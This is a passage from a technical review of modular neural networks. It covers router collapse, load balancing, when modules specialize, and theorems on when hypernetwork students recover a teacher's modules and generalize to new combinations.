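Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues (2019) had already identified this problem in *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation*. They call it a chicken-and-egg problem because the router has to evaluate modules that haven't learned anything yet, while the modules learn only from the examples the router sends them.

They illustrate collapse with points scattered around two different lines. Three modules, each of which can represent one line, start with random slopes. If one module happens to fit both groups of points better than the others do, the router sends it all the points. Training then moves it to a compromise between the two lines, which increases its advantage over the untrained modules. The other modules are in fact worse at each step, but the router's choices don't reflect how well they could perform if they were trained.

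Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Modular Networks*, found that collapsed networks fit the data less well than networks that used all their modules. Collapse is therefore a poor solution even by the standard used in training, and the difficulty is escaping it.

The mathematics of soft routing suggests why that is slow. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, study routers that turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, the usual choice. If there are two modules and the neglected one has probability $p$, their equation for gradient descent in small steps reduces to

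$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2a\,p^2 (1-p)^2,$$

where $a$ is the advantage of shifting work to the neglected module. A small $p$ slows recovery twice over. The module has little influence on the output, so its score receives only a small gradient, and a given change in the score then moves a small probability only slightly. For a constant advantage, the time to recover is roughly proportional to $1/p$, so a module with a probability of 0.001 needs about ten times as long as one with 0.01. In practice the advantage may also stay small, because the neglected module's own training slows in proportion to $p$.

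Besides collapse, Rosenbaum and colleagues describe overfitting, in which the router has too much freedom. For example, if three modules multiply their input by 3, 0.1 and 0.8, a router that can apply up to three of them in a row can produce 19 different slopes. If the data follow one noisy line, the router can use a different slope for each small group of points and fit the noise. The researchers call the choice between collapse and overfitting the "flexibility dilemma", since too little flexibility makes the router treat different cases alike and too much makes it treat nearly every example as a special case.

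One way to limit the router's freedom is to show it only a task label, as in Mittal and colleagues' label-routed network. Rosenbaum and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where each task was to choose among five related classes. In the most flexible design, routers without the task label performed no better than chance. In more restricted designs, some learned, but they ended about 30% below routers that had the label and did worse than a network with no routing. The label made much more difference here than in Mittal and colleagues' experiments. But Rosenbaum and colleagues also used hard routing, and most of their routers learned by trial and error, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

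### Giving modules time to improve

If the difficulty is that the modules and router learn at the same time, training them separately might help. Rosenbaum and colleagues found that slowing the router's learning made early training more stable, though not in every case.

Kirsch and colleagues' method stores a choice of modules for every training example. From time to time, it samples a few alternatives from the router and keeps whichever choice scores best on how well it predicts the correct answer and how likely the router is to select it. Between these updates, the modules train on the examples assigned to them and the router learns to predict the stored choices. A weak module thus gets many training steps before it can lose its examples, and Kirsch and colleagues report that these extra steps are essential to avoid collapse.

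The method was tested on a task with two rules. The inputs came from two clusters, and the correct output was a rotated copy of the input for one cluster and a rescaled copy for the other. The network learned to use one module per cluster, with almost no error, without being told which cluster an input came from. But Mittal and colleagues later found the most severe problems on tasks with many rules.

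The gains on real data were mixed. On a standard newspaper text dataset, a network that chose one of 15 modules for each word reached a perplexity of 229.7 (lower values mean better predictions). A network that always used the same three modules reached 241.3, despite doing three times as much computation in its modules. On photographs, the modular network fitted the training images better than a non-modular one but did no better on new images, because the router overfitted.

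Later theory supports training in stages. In a simplified setting where the data come from hidden clusters, *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) proves that a mixture of experts can find those clusters. At first all the experts train, and each cluster has some experts that happen to suit it slightly better. The router then learns to send each cluster to those experts. The experts then start afresh and learn without interference from the other clusters. The proof applies only to this procedure, so it doesn't imply that ordinary joint training would find the clusters.

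### Rewarding balance

A more common remedy is load balancing, which adds a penalty to the training loss when some modules do more work than others. This directly counters collapse, but it can also prevent a sensible division of work. *From Task Mixtures to Specialized Experts* (2026) proves that equal use of the modules conflicts with specialization whenever some tasks are more common than others. If one task makes up 70% of the data and three others make up 10% each, a perfectly specialized network uses its modules in those same proportions, and a balancing penalty pushes it away from them. Mittal and colleagues' rules were all equally common, so this problem would not show up in their data.

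Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided one layer of an image classifier into modules and sent each image only to the module that responded most strongly. The training loss rewarded both equal use of the modules across all images and clear choices for individual images, which together encourage high mutual information between images and modules. For comparison, they trained a separate router with ordinary load balancing.

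The table shows their results on 100 classes of photographs. A network without modules classified 58.8% of the photographs correctly. Specialization is the mutual information between module and image class, divided by its maximum, so it corresponds to one minus inverse mutual information, with classes in place of rules.

| Modules | Accuracy, learned router | Accuracy, competition | Specialization, learned router | Specialization, competition |
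|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57.6% | 57.9% | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 55.5% | 57.8% | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 51.0% | 56.8% | 0.33 | 0.47 |

With 16 modules, the learned router kept the equivalent of 14.3 in use, so load balancing had largely prevented collapse, but accuracy was nearly 8 points lower than without modules. Competition avoided most of that loss, and related classes tended to share a module. However, specialization stayed below half its maximum, and modules did not improve accuracy over the undivided network in these tests. Nobody knows the right way to divide these photographs among modules, so the tests could not use an oracle to measure how much better the modules could have done.

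### Comparisons with the true division

Two studies from 2026 include something close to an oracle, and the true division did not improve accuracy much in either. In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on sentences about up to 50 kinds of fact, such as which country a city is in. Some models had only the usual training loss, some also had load balancing, and some had an extra loss that taught the router to send each kind of fact to a particular expert.

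Only this last group developed a clear match between experts and kinds of fact. With load balancing, each kind of fact was still spread over many experts. All three groups had similar accuracy, though the supervised router did slightly better when there were more experts. Weaker specialization therefore made little difference to accuracy on this task. The test sentences were a random sample, so the results don't show whether better-matched experts would do better on combinations deliberately left out of training.

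Pandey (2026), in *More Experts, Worse Dynamics*, found a case where the true division didn't help. The task was to predict the next value in a series that was first chaotic, then regularly oscillating, then mostly noise. With four experts, the router sent nearly everything to one, despite penalties for unbalanced use and for experts that were too similar. Average error was higher than with a single expert. Even when the router was trained on the true labels throughout, the network still did worse overall than a single expert.

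The way the experts were combined may explain this. Most mixtures average the experts' outputs, but Pandey's network averaged the operators that carry its internal state from one step to the next. Suppose two experts each preserve 95% of a signal per step but rotate it by angles that differ by a quarter turn. Either expert alone preserves about 60% of the signal after ten steps. Because the rotations partly cancel, an equal blend of the two preserves only 67% per step and about 2% after ten steps. Supervision can reduce this blending, but soft routing still allows it. As with Bahdanau and colleagues' chains of modules, the weakness lay in how the parts were connected.

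## What makes separate modules specialize during training

Collapsed routing is only one reason modules fail to specialize. Even when a designer fixes the routing in advance, a module can come to rely on information irrelevant to its intended job. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023) worked out when this happens in *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, using networks simple enough to solve exactly.

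### A task with two kinds of feature

In Jarvis and colleagues' task, an agent has to reach an object. Suppose there are eight objects, one for each combination of size (large or small), shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). The input describes the object by its three features, each with a value of 1 or −1, and by its position, given by eight inputs of which only one is on. The output also has two parts. One is a series of left or right turns, each determined by a single feature. For example, size might determine the first turn and shape the second, while colour doesn't matter. The other part is a memorized routine, with a separate output for each object. The researchers call the features and turns compositional because different objects share them, and the positions and routines non-compositional because each belongs to one object.

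A network could learn that large objects call for a left turn, or it could learn the correct turn for each of the eight positions. Both solutions fit the training data, but only the first generalizes to a new object.

The two solutions differ in rank, which is the number of independent patterns a learner has to see. The features have a rank of 3, so three objects can be enough to determine how features map to turns. The whole dataset has a rank of 8, so a network that treats it as a single problem has to train on every object. Jarvis and colleagues define systematic generalization as finding the lower-rank part of a dataset and learning it separately from the rest. Three randomly chosen objects are enough to learn the feature mapping 57% of the time, four are enough 91% of the time, and five are always enough. With ten features, ten well-chosen objects out of 1,024 would be enough.

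### Why a network without modules mixes them

The networks in this theory are linear. They compute $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$, with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step in between. Such a network learns its task as a set of separate "modes", each of which links a pattern of inputs to the pattern of outputs that tends to occur with it. If training starts from small weights, the network's value for a mode grows as

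$$\pi(t) = \frac{\lambda/\delta}{1 - \left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\delta \pi_0}\right) e^{-2\lambda t/\tau}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the correlation between the two patterns, $\delta$ is the variance of the input pattern, $\pi_0$ is the starting value and $\tau$ sets the time scale. The value stays near zero for a while, then rises quickly and levels off at $\lambda/\delta$, which is the correct value. The wait is roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$, so the network learns strong modes first.

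Jarvis and colleagues derived the strengths for every dataset of this kind. With $N$ objects, and with $a$ and $b$ for the strength of the position inputs and the routine outputs, there are three of them:

$$\lambda_1 = \frac{\sqrt{(N+a)(N+b)}}{N}, \quad \lambda_2 = \frac{\sqrt{(N+a)\,b}}{N}, \quad \lambda_3 = \frac{\sqrt{ab}}{N}.$$

The table shows what they mean for the eight objects when $a = b = 1$.

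| Inputs in the mode | Outputs in the mode | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Size or shape, and position | Turns and routines | 1.125 |
| Colour and position | Routines | 0.375 |
| Position | Routines | 0.125 |

The network learns the first kind of mode about three times as fast as the second and nine times as fast as the third. The first kind contains the turns, but it also contains position, so learning the turns first doesn't make the solution systematic. Every large object has a position, so position inputs correlate with the turns, and gradient descent raises the weights from both size and position. After training on all eight objects, 8/9 of the output for the first turn comes from size and 1/9 from position. In general, position contributes $a/(N+a)$, which is never zero. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that a network without modules can't learn a fully systematic solution for any dataset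 of this kind. They also simulated four alternatives to gradient descent, which changed how fast the network learned but not what it learned.

To test the consequences, they trained networks on three of the eight objects. The networks generalized to the other five when the dataset contained only features and turns, but not when it also included positions with $a = 4$, even on the turns alone.

Saying that the network "did not generalize" applies a strict standard, though. For these three training objects, the theory implies that the outputs for the turns on unseen objects all have the right sign but only 20% to 60% of the right size. The squared error is therefore large, but an agent that only needed to tell left from right would turn the correct way every time. The proof shows that some dependence on position is unavoidable, which is weaker than showing that the network will give wrong answers.

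### Which division is enough

Jarvis and colleagues show that giving the turns and the routines a module each doesn't solve the problem if both modules still receive the whole input. The two modules no longer share any modes, so each can learn at its own speed, but the module for turns still learns the correlation with position and reaches exactly the same final solution as before. In a linear network trained to completion from very small weights, what one output learns doesn't depend on which other outputs share its hidden layer.

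The division that works also separates the inputs, so that one module connects features to turns and the other connects positions to routines. The first module's problem then has rank 3, and the module solves it systematically because it never receives position.

This condition is hard to meet because the designer has to know in advance which inputs are compositional. In the robot example, the designer would have to know that the module for pushing should receive the type of action and nothing that identifies the particular task. Jarvis and colleagues leave open how a network could find the division by itself. Later work addresses this problem with hypernetworks, which produce the weights of other networks.

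The condition is even harder to meet with photographs, because a designer can't disconnect the irrelevant features. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module for "red" whose training images often contain Ferraris. The module may learn to respond to the logo and then fail to find a red ball. Similarly, the shape modules of D'Amario and colleagues seemed to rely partly on colour.

### A check with handwritten digits

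Jarvis and colleagues trained convolutional networks, a standard type for images, to see whether the theory applies beyond linear networks. Each image showed three handwritten digits side by side, which together formed a number from 0 to 999. The networks had 30 compositional outputs, ten for each digit, and 1,000 non-compositional outputs, one for each possible number. One network used the same convolutional layers for both kinds of output. The other had two parallel sets of layers, each half as large, one for each kind. The researchers averaged the results over ten runs and scaled the errors to start at 1.

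In the split network, the error on the individual digits fell close to 0 on both training and test images. The shared network did equally well on test images at first. But from around epoch 150 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), it learned part of the digit task together with the whole numbers, and by the end it generalized far worse. As expected, neither network could name whole numbers in the test images, because those numbers were absent from training and their outputs had no examples to learn from.

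However, splitting the network made it worse at whole numbers. Its error on that task stayed at about 0.4 even on the training images, because the half handling it could no longer use what the other half had learned about digits. Sharing had helped with this task while harming the other. The results are squared errors rather than percentages of correct digits, so it isn't clear how many more digits the shared network would have misread.

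The experiment supports the theory only indirectly. Both halves of the split network received the whole image, so the split divided only the outputs. In the linear theory, that division doesn't affect the final solution, but in the experiment it had a large effect, probably because a nonlinear network has more freedom in what its hidden layers compute. Training on 1,000 whole numbers can lead shared layers to learn features that identify particular images, and those features don't help with new images.

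### Why training favours sharing

Training often doesn't produce separate processing, even if it generalizes better. *Make Haste Slowly*, a follow-up by Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), suggests why. Its networks used the common nonlinear function ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and learned the properties of objects in three contexts. Some properties applied in every context and others in only one, so a group of neurons for each context would have been a natural solution.

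No neuron specialized in a single context. One group was active in all three, and each of the others was active in two. With five contexts, each of these other groups was active in four. The groups overlapped and had to correct one another's errors, but this arrangement learned fastest. *Make Haste Slowly* proves this for the three-context task, among all arrangements available to a network with one hidden layer. The proof shows that removing an input or output from a group of neurons can only weaken its strongest mode, and weaker modes take longer to learn. Specialization therefore slows learning, because it means ignoring some of the available information. Sharing increased when a second hidden layer was added, and the network used the whole first layer in every context.

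In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that whether neurons specialize depends strongly on the initial weights, and that an imbalance among those weights can favour specialization.

### How few links are few enough

Béna and Goodman gave two modules separate inputs from the start and varied how much information could pass between them. The network had to report two digits in an order that depended on whether their sum was odd or even, so each module needed only one bit from the other.

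Each module had 25 neurons, which allows 625 links in each direction. If a fraction $p$ of these links exists, the structural modularity is

$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}.$$

This formula helps explain why specialization could still be weak above $Q = 0.4$. At that value, one in nine of the possible links between the modules remains, or about 69 in each direction, which is far more than a module needs to pass on one bit. A single link in each direction gives a $Q$ of 0.498, which is in the narrow range where specialization was strong. However, accuracy increased with the number of links, so the most specialized networks were not the best at the task.

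Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways, with similar results. The main one was to freeze the trained network and train a second network to identify each digit from the activity of one module. They rescaled its accuracy so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. The specialization of the whole network is

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|(A_{11} - A_{12}) - (A_{21} - A_{22})\big|,$$

where $A_{mk}$ is the rescaled accuracy for digit $k$ from module $m$. If each module reveals its own digit with an accuracy of 91% and the other with 55%, the rescaled values are 0.9 and 0.5, and $F$ is 0.4. To score 1, each module must reveal its own digit perfectly and nothing about the other.

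Rossigneux and Haroun report a similar gap between structure and function in image classifiers. Forcing the weights to concentrate within modules reduced accuracy and didn't give the modules meaningful roles.

### Scarce resources and separate inputs

The number of links mattered most when each module received only its own digit, because information about the other digit could then reach it only through the links. When both modules received both digits, specialization was weaker and depended mainly on module size. It appeared when a module had too few neurons to recognize both digits.

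As well as finding that correlated digits reduced specialization, Béna and Goodman found that modules specialized more when their inputs came from two different sets of letters. Learning to recognize one set then helps less with the other, and learning both takes more capacity.

Specialization also depended on how the modules produced the answer. Modules specialized more when they fed into a shared output layer, and more still when their signals first passed through a bottleneck of five neurons. They specialized less when each had its own output and the more confident one determined the answer. In that design, one module often came to determine the answers, so it needed information about both digits. Competition did lead to specialization in Rossigneux and Haroun's networks, where the modules competed to process an input rather than to give the final answer.

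Specialization even changed while a network was processing a single example. With still images, it dropped as soon as densely linked modules exchanged information, then stayed level. With noisy images, which provided new evidence at each moment, it kept falling. When only one digit was visible, both modules began to specialize in that digit. A score taken only at the end of processing can therefore miss earlier specialization.

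### Two meanings of specialization

Both studies found that modules tend to use any helpful information that reaches them, so wiring them separately isn't enough to give them separate functions. The unwanted information arrives through the inputs in the linear theory and mostly through the links in the two-digit task. But limiting resources would not solve the problem Jarvis and colleagues describe, because a linear network with too few hidden neurons learns only its strongest modes, and the strongest mode mixes size with position.

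The studies also define specialization differently. For Jarvis and colleagues, a module specializes if it learns the compositional part of a task with no influence from the rest, and they want this so that the network can generalize from few examples. For Béna and Goodman, specialization is the degree to which two modules carry different information. They did not test whether specialization helps with new combinations.

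A network can meet one standard and fail the other. In the three-digit experiment, the half that reads individual digits meets Jarvis and colleagues' standard, but it carries information about all three digits, so a measure like Béna and Goodman's would show no preference for any of them. Conversely, two unconnected modules that each recognized one digit would score 1 on Béna and Goodman's measure, even if a later layer had memorized the answer for every pair of digits in training and failed on all other pairs.

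## When a modular learner recovers the hidden parts of its tasks

Jarvis and colleagues found that modules reached a fully systematic solution only when the designer had already sorted the inputs for them. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, asked when a network can work out the parts of its tasks from examples alone. Each of their modules is a set of weights rather than a subnetwork that takes turns with others. For each task, a hypernetwork adds several of these sets together to make a new network.

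### A teacher and a student

The tasks come from a network called the teacher, which the researchers built themselves so that they would know the true parts. It stores $M$ weight matrices, $\Theta_1$ to $\Theta_M$, and mixes a few of them for each task:

$$W = \sum_{m=1}^{M} z_m \Theta_m, \qquad y = a^\top \psi(Wx).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output, $\psi$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and $a$ is a set of output weights that all tasks share. The coefficients $z$ define the task. With six modules, $z = (0.6, 0.7, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ mixes modules 1 and 2 and leaves out the rest.

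The student has the same form as the teacher but starts with random matrices. It receives inputs and outputs, grouped by task, but not the coefficients or the teacher's matrices. For each task, it first keeps its matrices fixed and searches for the coefficients that best fit the examples. It then adjusts the matrices, which all tasks share, to reduce the remaining error. After training, the student adapts to a new task by changing only the coefficients.

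The student therefore gets examples of each new task, whereas networks answering Bahdanau and colleagues' visual questions had no practice on the unseen pairs. The test here is whether some mixture of the student's stored matrices fits the new combination.

### What the theorem requires

Schug and colleagues prove that if a student fits its training tasks perfectly on every possible input, it can also fit every other combination of the teacher's modules, under three main conditions. First, the training tasks need compositional support, meaning that every module appears in them. Second, they need connected support, which here means that a chain of tasks, each sharing a module with the next, links any two training tasks. Third, the student must have exactly as many modules and hidden units as the teacher. If any condition fails, a student can fit the training tasks perfectly and still get new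 combinations wrong.

There are technical requirements too. One is that the coefficients vary continuously, whereas many real tasks either involve a part or don't.

The proof starts with a single task. If two networks of this kind have the same number of hidden units and give the same output for every input, their hidden units must be essentially the same, though perhaps in a different order. A learner that fits one task perfectly therefore recovers the teacher's hidden units for that task, but not their order.

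More tasks with the same modules settle the order. If three tasks mix modules 1 and 2 in different proportions, the third task's coefficients are a weighted sum of the other two tasks' coefficients, and the same turns out to hold for the student's coefficients. If the student had stored the first two tasks in different orders, this sum would combine unrelated hidden units, and the student would almost certainly get the third task wrong. Three tasks are therefore enough for a pair of modules, and $k+1$ for a group of $k$. The order must then also match across groups that share a module, because the student stores the shared module in only one order.

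This is why the number of tasks can grow linearly with the number of modules. A chain of pairs (1–2, 2–3 and so on) links $M$ modules with $M-1$ pairs, which takes $3(M-1)$ tasks. That is 15 tasks for six modules and 297 for 100, although 100 modules have 4,950 possible pairs and about $10^{30}$ possible subsets.

Schug and colleagues prove that a student can handle every combination if and only if it recovers the teacher's matrices up to a linear transformation, so its modules don't have to match the teacher's one to one. A student might store $\Theta_1 + \Theta_2$ and $\Theta_1 - \Theta_2$, and get $\Theta_1$ by adding half of each. This student would score badly on Mittal and colleagues' specialization measures, which test for one module per rule, but it could still produce any mixture of the two matrices.

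### Six modules in two groups

Without connected support, a student can fit every training task perfectly and still fail on a new combination of modules. Suppose a teacher has six modules and the training tasks use the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 4–5 and 5–6. Every module appears, but no task combines one of the first three modules with one of the last three. Nothing then forces the student to store the two groups' hidden units in the same order, so it may fail on the pair 1–6.

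Suppose a teacher network has two hidden units and outputs the sum of their values after ReLU sets any negative ones to zero. For some input, module 1 contributes 1 to the first unit and −1 to the second, and module 6 does the same. Either module alone gives an output of 1. A student that stores module 6 with the two units swapped also outputs 1 for each module alone. When both modules are active, the teacher's units receive 2 and −2, so it outputs 2, but the student's units both receive 0, so it outputs 0. The student can change the strength of each module, but in general no choice of strengths corrects the error for all inputs.

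Adding the pair 3–4 to training fixes this. The student can fit that pair only if modules 3 and 4 have their units in the same order, and the other pairs extend this order to all six modules. The student can then solve the pair 1–6 without having trained on it.

In the earlier example, splitting the training tasks into two groups left a number that could shift between actions and objects. Here the split leaves the order of the hidden units undetermined. More training on the same tasks wouldn't help in either case, because the learner already fits them. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) proposes a similar rule for inferences such as concluding that a > c from a > b and b > c. If the training facts leave one of the relations undetermined, the learner shouldn't be able to reach the conclusion until it gets a new fact.

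Schug and colleagues tested the condition with a six-module teacher by measuring how closely the student's hidden units matched the teacher's. The match was close when the training tasks were connected and noticeably worse when they weren't, even though the training error was below $10^{-7}$ in every experiment.

### A student with too much room

A student that is larger than its teacher can also fit the training tasks in the wrong way. In the extreme case, it has one module per task and learns nothing about what the tasks share. Extra hidden units can cause a subtler failure. Suppose the teacher has one hidden unit, with weights $A$, $B$ and $C$ in its three modules, and the training tasks are the pairs 1–2 and 2–3. Schug and colleagues construct a student with three hidden units:

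| Student's hidden unit | Module 1 | Module 2 | Module 3 | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $A$ | $B$ | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | $B$ | $C$ | 1 |
| Third | 0 | $B$ | 0 | −1 |

On the pair 1–2, the second and third units cancel, which leaves the correct $\psi(A + B)$. On the pair 2–3, the first and third units cancel. But on the new pair 1–3, the student computes $\psi(A) + \psi(C)$ instead of $\psi(A + C)$. If $A$ contributes 1 and $C$ contributes −1 for some input, the student outputs 1 and the teacher outputs 0.

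In practice, students that were slightly too large learned better than students of exactly the right size, because they could reduce the training error more easily. When each module was either on or off, recovery of the teacher's modules got noticeably worse once the student had more than 8 times as many hidden units or more than twice as many modules as the teacher. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, didn't fix this. When the coefficients varied continuously, extra size did no harm. Schug and colleagues take this as a sign that the learning process favours good solutions in that case. The size condition rules out solutions that fit the training data perfectly without recovering the modules, but even when such solutions exist, training won't necessarily find them.

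### Hypernetworks against monolithic learners

For a harder test, Schug and colleagues built the "hyperteacher", whose modules determine the weights of several layers. Each task uses up to $K$ of the $M$ modules, and the student must work out a new task from only 256 examples. They held out a quarter of the possible sets of modules from training.

They compared two hypernetworks with two monolithic methods that also adapt to each task. ANIL learns features that all tasks share and adapts only the final layer. MAML learns starting values for all the weights and adjusts every weight for each task. The linear hypernetwork mixes its stored weights directly, as the student in the theorem does, while the nonlinear one passes the task's coefficients through a small network first. All four had similar numbers of parameters.

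Accuracy is the percentage of inputs for which the largest of the student's eight outputs is in the same position as the teacher's. The table lists accuracy first for sets of modules used in training, then for held-out sets.

| Modules in the teacher | Maximum per task | ANIL | MAML | Linear hypernetwork | Nonlinear hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 66.2 / 60.8 | 68.1 / 55.4 | 88.3 / 76.4 | 98.0 / 90.9 |
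| 8 | 2 | 60.1 / 59.8 | 61.3 / 60.6 | 90.1 / 87.5 | 97.0 / 96.1 |
| 8 | 4 | 60.6 / 60.6 | 62.9 / 62.8 | 93.6 / 93.5 | 95.7 / 95.7 |

The hypernetworks did far better on new combinations than ANIL and MAML, and Schug and colleagues conclude that modular but not monolithic architectures generalize compositionally. The table supports a narrower conclusion. With eight modules, ANIL and MAML scored less than one point lower on new combinations than on familiar ones, which they had not learned well either. With four modules, MAML dropped 13 points, but the linear hypernetwork dropped 12. The hyperteacher is itself a linear hypernetwork, so the modular students had the right form for its tasks from the start. ANIL and MAML are also only two of many monolithic designs, and Redhardt and colleagues later got ordinary networks to generalize on this family of tasks.

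The hypernetworks' failures are better evidence of whether they had found the parts. When training left out one module entirely, the hypernetworks did worse than ANIL and MAML on tasks that needed it. They also failed after training on one module at a time, which provides compositional but not connected support. With eight modules, the linear and nonlinear hypernetworks scored 88% and 96% on the single-module tasks but about 30% on tasks that combined two modules. ANIL and MAML scored 57% and 49% on the combined tasks, perhaps because they can change more of the network for each task. So a hypernetwork that has stored its parts in incompatible ways can do worse than a network that isn't modular.

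Schug and colleagues also varied connectedness while keeping the number of tasks similar. With eight modules, the connected version had 24 sets of modules, including pairs that linked every module to its neighbours. The disconnected version had 20 sets, but its pairs stayed within modules 1–4 or within modules 5–8. The test used ten pairs that were in neither version, each combining a module from 1–4 with one from 5–8. After connected training, a simple linear readout could identify a new task's modules almost perfectly from the student's coefficients. After disconnected training, it did much worse. The nonlinear hypernetwork showed the same pattern, which is surprising because the theorem doesn't cover it.

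### More parts than in training

According to the theorem, a perfect student can combine any number of modules, but the trained hypernetworks couldn't. The next table shows their accuracy on new tasks after training on tasks that each used at most two of the eight modules.

| Modules in the new task | ANIL | MAML | Linear hypernetwork | Nonlinear hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.8 | 60.5 | 87.5 | 95.9 |
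| 4 | 59.8 | 60.0 | 82.6 | 77.8 |
| 8 | 58.6 | 58.0 | 60.6 | 33.1 |

The nonlinear hypernetwork was the best at combining two modules and by far the worst at combining eight. Training on combinations of up to four modules raised eight-module accuracy to 88% for the linear hypernetwork and 84% for the nonlinear one.

Part of the difficulty seems to be finding the coefficients. The hypernetworks had only ten steps to adapt to a task, and preliminary experiments suggested that more steps helped, though not enough to solve the problem. A student can therefore have useful modules and still fail because it doesn't find the right mixture of them, much as the module networks for visual questions failed when they had good modules but the wrong layout.

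### Preferences and goals in grid worlds

In the next two experiments, the tasks no longer came from a sum of weight matrices. In one, an agent moves around a small grid and collects coloured objects. Its preferences among the eight colours are a mixture of up to three of eight basic preference patterns. The learner watches the agent behave optimally in some grids and then predicts the value of each possible action in others. Both hypernetworks made smaller errors than ANIL and MAML on new mixtures of preferences. Their errors rose when training left out one pattern or split the patterns into two unconnected groups.

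The other experiment resembles the robot-arm example. An agent in a maze has to reach a particular object and perform a particular action on it. There are five mazes, five types of object, two actions and four quadrants where the object can be, which makes 200 possible goals. Training left out a quarter of them, and the learner saw one demonstration of each new goal. The hypernetworks again chose the best action more often than ANIL and MAML. When training left out one quadrant altogether, the hypernetworks' accuracy dropped more than that of the monolithic learners, which suggests they had relied more on the structure of the goals.

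The test on new goals was fairly easy, however. Any two features of a goal, such as a maze and an object, occur together in at least eight of the 200 goals. A quarter of the goals were held out at random, so the network almost certainly saw every such pair in training, and only the full sets of four features were new. Extra modules and hidden units did no harm in either grid world, even though the goals were discrete, so it isn't clear how far the limits on student size apply outside the teacher-student experiments.

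*On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) applied a hypernetwork to ARC-1D, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a transformation of a row of coloured cells from a few examples. One test combined "mirror" and "fill", which the network had seen separately but never together. Giving the network a label for each task made it better at familiar tasks but worse at new ones. A label may let a network learn a separate solution for every task, much like a student with one module per task. Exact solutions were clearer for wholly new transformations than for new combinations of known ones.

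### Reaching the perfect solution

The theorem describes students that have already reached zero error with unlimited data, and Schug and colleagues say they can't guarantee that gradient descent will get there. They point to Jarvis and colleagues' analysis of linear modules as a first step towards a theory of how such training proceeds. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* shows that the initial weights mattered on the sine-wave task. A randomly initialized modular network did worse than a monolithic one, but a modular network with specially chosen initial weights beat both.

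A number of training tasks that grows only linearly with the number of modules may also be too few when data is limited. In the hyperteacher experiments, the number of training tasks needed to reach 90% accuracy on new combinations grew unfavourably with the number of modules. Accuracy also fell when the student had fewer examples per task.

### Two sprites in one image

The requirement of compositional support comes from work on images. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, trained networks to draw a picture of two simple shapes, or sprites, from a list of their positions, shapes, sizes and colours. They described the process as

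$$f(z) = C\big(\varphi_1(z_1), \varphi_2(z_2)\big),$$

where $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ each draw one sprite and $C$ lays one drawing over the other. Their modular network had a separate part for each sprite, and the designers supplied $C$. It therefore began with much of what Schug and colleagues' student had to discover: which properties belong to which sprite, and how the parts combine.

Even then, seeing every sprite in training may not be enough. If the front sprite always hides the same part of the back one, the training images contain no information about the hidden part. Wiedemer and colleagues call their stronger condition "sufficient support". For each version of a sprite, the training images must vary enough in the other sprite to reveal everything about it. Their proof recovers each part from the way the image changes when one property changes. By the chain rule,

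$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial \varphi_k}\,\frac{\partial \varphi_k}{\partial z_k}.$$

The left side is observable and $C$ is known, so the equation determines how $\varphi_k$ changes, except where $\partial C / \partial \varphi_k$ is zero, as it is for a hidden pixel. Enough different images supply the missing information. This determines $\varphi_k$ up to an unknown constant, like the shift between actions and objects. The theorem removes the constant by assuming one point where the network's parts are already correct.

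In the main experiment, one sprite in each training image stayed near a base setting while the other varied freely. This is much like learning every object with action 1 and every action with object 1. The table shows image quality as $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect images and 0 for a network that does no better than always drawing the average image.

| Network | Training images | $R^2$, familiar combinations | $R^2$, all combinations |
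|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | Random combinations | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Monolithic | One sprite near its base setting | 0.95 | −0.50 |
| Modular | One sprite near its base setting | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Modular | Sprites always close together | 0.87 | 0.59 |

The contrast between the monolithic and modular networks is more convincing here than in the hyperteacher experiments, because the monolithic network had learned the familiar images just as well. It could also draw all combinations when training included random ones, but not when the training images varied one sprite at a time.

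The last row shows a case without sufficient support, where the sprites overlapped so much that parts of the back one were never visible. But another modular network, which used transparency to combine the sprites, reached 0.98 on all combinations even though its design can't satisfy the condition. Sufficient support guarantees success for a perfectly fitted network, but some networks succeed without it. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) found that image generators get worse at new combinations when training gives them coarse or incomplete information about the contents of each image. The paper tentatively links this finding to the support conditions, which do not directly cover such cases.

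### Finding the parts of an image

Later proofs drop the assumption that the network is given the properties of each object. The network then has to divide an image into "slots", one per object, before it can recombine them. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) treats dividing and recombining as separate problems, since a network may divide familiar images correctly and still fail on new combinations. In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023), the training images never showed two balls in the upper half of the picture. A network that drew each part separately and added the results could still produce such images, but a network without this restriction couldn't.

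In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) extended these results to objects that affect one another, such as through reflections. They assume that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects do. For example, the two halves of a car have to move together, but the car can move without changing the street. If the network allows only simple interactions between slots, it can't split an object across two slots and still draw it correctly.

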